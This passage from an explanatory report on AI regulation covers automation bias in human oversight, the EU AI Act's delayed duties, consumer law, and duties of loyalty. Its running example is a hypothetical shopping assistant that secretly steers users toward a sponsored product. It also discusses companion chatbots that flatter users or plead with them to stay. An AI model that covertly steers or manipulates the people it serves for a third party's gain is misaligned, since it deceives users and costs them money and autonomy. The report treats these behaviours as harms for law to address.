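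Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the two people don't make the same mistakes, and adding a co-pilot did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

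These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay came partly because standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the oversight duties did not change. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gives the EU more time.

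Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still did worse when the chatbot's advice contained errors. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that Article 14 places the duty on the supplier, who doesn't control some causes of the bias, such as the reviewer's workload and surroundings.

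### Can human oversight work?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that expect officials to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research Green reviewed suggests that people usually can't do this reliably. Requiring oversight can then do harm by reassuring the public and making it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the decision instead of on the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

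Green wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all, then show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the results to public review. He doesn't want to remove people from these decisions.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides evidence that human oversight can work. It examines staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike many people in laboratory studies, they had other information about each family, from the call and from county records. The study shows that review can catch errors in good conditions, but it does not show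 that a law requiring review will create those conditions.

An agency could check whether its reviewers improve on its software by slipping cases with known answers into their normal work. The test has to include right recommendations as well as wrong ones, because reviewers can add errors by overturning right ones. Suppose the agency makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a year and its software is wrong in 5% of them. If reviewers catch 60% of the 500 errors, they correct 300. If they also overturn 2% of the 9,500 right recommendations, they add 190 errors, for a net gain of 110 right decisions. At 4%, they would add 380 errors, leaving 80 more wrong decisions than with no review.

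Review also costs money. Spending ten minutes on each of those 10,000 cases would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. An agency that budgets 30 seconds a case pays for only 83 hours, which hardly gives reviewers time to do more than approve the recommendations.

### An assistant that praises a sponsored product

In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, the maker secretly pays the assistant's provider $20 per sale, and the shopper ends up $30 worse off. The table shows how the main laws probably apply. No court seems to have decided such a case about a chatbot.

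| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it forbid the hidden sponsorship? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Probably not, unless the assistant is part of an online platform |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Very probably |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Very probably, with extra rules if the assistant can make the purchase |
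| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Very probably |
| California and New York laws on companion chatbots | In force | No |

The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

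The vacuum cleaner might meet every condition except the last, because a $30 loss is hardly significant for one person. The ban also mentions harm to a group, and a million shoppers would lose $30 million between them, but it is unclear whether small losses can be added up this way. The act's preamble says that advertising that is ordinary and complies with the law isn't in itself harmful manipulation. An assistant that secretly steered people's retirement savings into a sponsor's bad fund would be a much more likely target.

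Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The law defines a platform as a service, such as a social network or marketplace, that makes its users' content available to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit this definition, though a marketplace's own assistant might. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 25 also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

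The same act requires platforms to label ads and to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't use profiles of their users. A shopper can learn how the system works in general from a list of criteria such as price, popularity and relevance, but not whether someone paid to put a particular vacuum cleaner at the top.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, best fits automated advisers that recommend products. It bans traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers if doing so is likely to change a purchasing decision. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that don't disclose payment for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, so a chatbot's shortlist plausibly counts.

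A label would disclose the hidden payment, although more than half of the people who saw labels in the e-book experiment still chose a sponsored book. A labelled recommendation could still break the directive if it left out information that shoppers need. An assistant that lists the faults of every vacuum cleaner except the sponsored one might break it, but a regulator would have to show that the omission was likely to affect what people bought.

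### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The act would keep the directive's main rules and ban every business that has an interface from making it deceptive or manipulative, which would close the gap in the Digital Services Act. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU. Parliament and member states still have to agree on a text. According to *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments by German academics, the act should be fully binding by 2030.

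The most relevant new rules are in Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to approve every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the provider is paid to propose a purchase or has a conflict of interest, the assistant would have to disclose this and ask for approval whatever the consumer had chosen. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the law firm William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An assistant funded by commissions would have to keep asking for approval, even from consumers who would let a subscription-funded one shop on its own.

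This gives providers a reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because people who want an assistant to shop for them won't want constant interruptions. But for assistants that do have conflicts, the safeguard is a person clicking "approve". Someone who has approved forty harmless orders of washing powder may approve the next one without reading that the brand paid to have it recommended. Green's objection to officials who sign off on an algorithm's decisions would then apply to shoppers too.

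Article 26 also has gaps. It doesn't cover financial services, where bad advice can cost people most. An assistant that only recommends a product and leaves the user to buy it elsewhere also falls outside the definition, although the general rules on hidden advertising would still apply. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports the law firm Bristows' view that a system stays within the definition even if the user approves every purchase. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use AI agents.

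The Commission's own assessment favoured banning personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposal bans only profiling-based ads that are aimed at minors or based on sensitive data, such as health. Someone who tells a chatbot about money worries could therefore still see ads based on those worries.

### The United States

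The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law whose Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Someone who asks an automated adviser for the best vacuum cleaner could reasonably assume that nobody had paid for the answer, and would probably want to know if someone had. The FTC's guides on endorsements also call for clear disclosure when an endorser has a connection to the seller that people wouldn't expect. The guides aren't binding rules, and they were written mainly with human endorsers in mind. But FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if an AI product is steering them because of a commercial relationship.

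The closest precedent may be the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling higher places to the companies it ranked. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's public promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers would make it easier to bring a case against OpenAI if ads ever did influence them.

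The FTC can demand internal documents, so it may be able to find payments that nobody could detect from the answers. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Expected penalties may therefore be small compared with the profit from steering.

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even if they aren't deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, so this test is easier to meet than the AI Act's. It would be harder to show that people couldn't reasonably avoid harm from a labelled recommendation.

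### Chatbots that hold attention

State laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with self-harm and with people mistaking a chatbot for a human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on self-harm and requires companies to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

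Neither law would stop a companion app from pleading with an adult who says goodbye. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that restriction. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine also doesn't address flattery, which influenced people just as much when they knew its source.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to dealing with steering. It requires the chatbots to label any product they advertise in a conversation and disclose who sponsored it. It also bars companies from using what people tell the chatbot to choose the ads. The law doesn't cover general shopping assistants.

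The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions that encourage excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and a parallel one on children are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. For the most part, companies would only have to let people switch these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. The Commission considered having the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. Of those who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% preferred to opt in to such features.

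An off switch helps people who know they are using an app more than they want to. It helps less when people don't notice, and it is unclear what an off switch for flattery would be. To use one, people would also have to prefer the less agreeable chatbot, and many don't.

### Should an assistant owe its users loyalty?

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put a client's interests ahead of their own. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending a version of this duty to digital companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argues that people depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and can't see what they do with it. A company that invites such trust should therefore owe its users care, confidentiality and loyalty, and should not use what it learns against them. These duties would be lighter than a doctor's and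 would still allow companies to earn money from advertising.

In the vacuum cleaner example, a duty of loyalty would require more than disclosure. The assistant couldn't recommend the worse model for $20 even if it labelled the recommendation, because a lawyer generally can't betray a client just by announcing it. The assistant could still show an ad below an honest answer.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised the idea of a duty of loyalty to users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, so a second duty to users would conflict with the first whenever steering users is profitable. They also think the comparison with doctors fails, because doctors don't usually make a living by letting other companies market things to their patients, whereas a social network funded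 by advertising does something very similar with its users. A strict duty would outlaw that business model, while one loose enough to allow it would change little. Khan and Pozen also fear that a vague promise of loyalty would reduce the pressure on legislators to limit the power of the largest companies or restrict how they earn money.

Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have never entitled them to break the law, so a legal duty to users would only limit how a company can make a profit. That answers the objection about shareholders, but not the one about vagueness. A judge can tell that taking $20 to recommend a worse vacuum cleaner is disloyal, but would find it much harder to decide whether an agreeable tone is disloyal when users ask for it and it also keeps them coming back.

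The comparison with doctors fits a chatbot better than it fits the social networks Khan and Pozen had in mind. People describe their symptoms, debts and marriages to a chatbot and ask what they should do, which few people ask of a news feed. American courts have begun to treat shopping agents as acting for their users, but they have not yet done so to decide whose interests the agents must serve. According to Legal 500, an appeals court held in August 2026, on the evidence before it, that the person directing Perplexity's shopping agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems under computer-crime law. That ruling decides only who is responsible for the access.

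Congress has not passed a general duty of loyalty, although Senator Brian Schatz first introduced a bill for one in 2018. A narrower rule would bar a company that recommends products from taking payment that depends on which one it recommends. This would avoid much of the vagueness and is closer to the limits on business models that Khan and Pozen prefer. It would also ban the $20 payment in the example, so nobody would have to prove why the assistant praised the vacuum cleaner.
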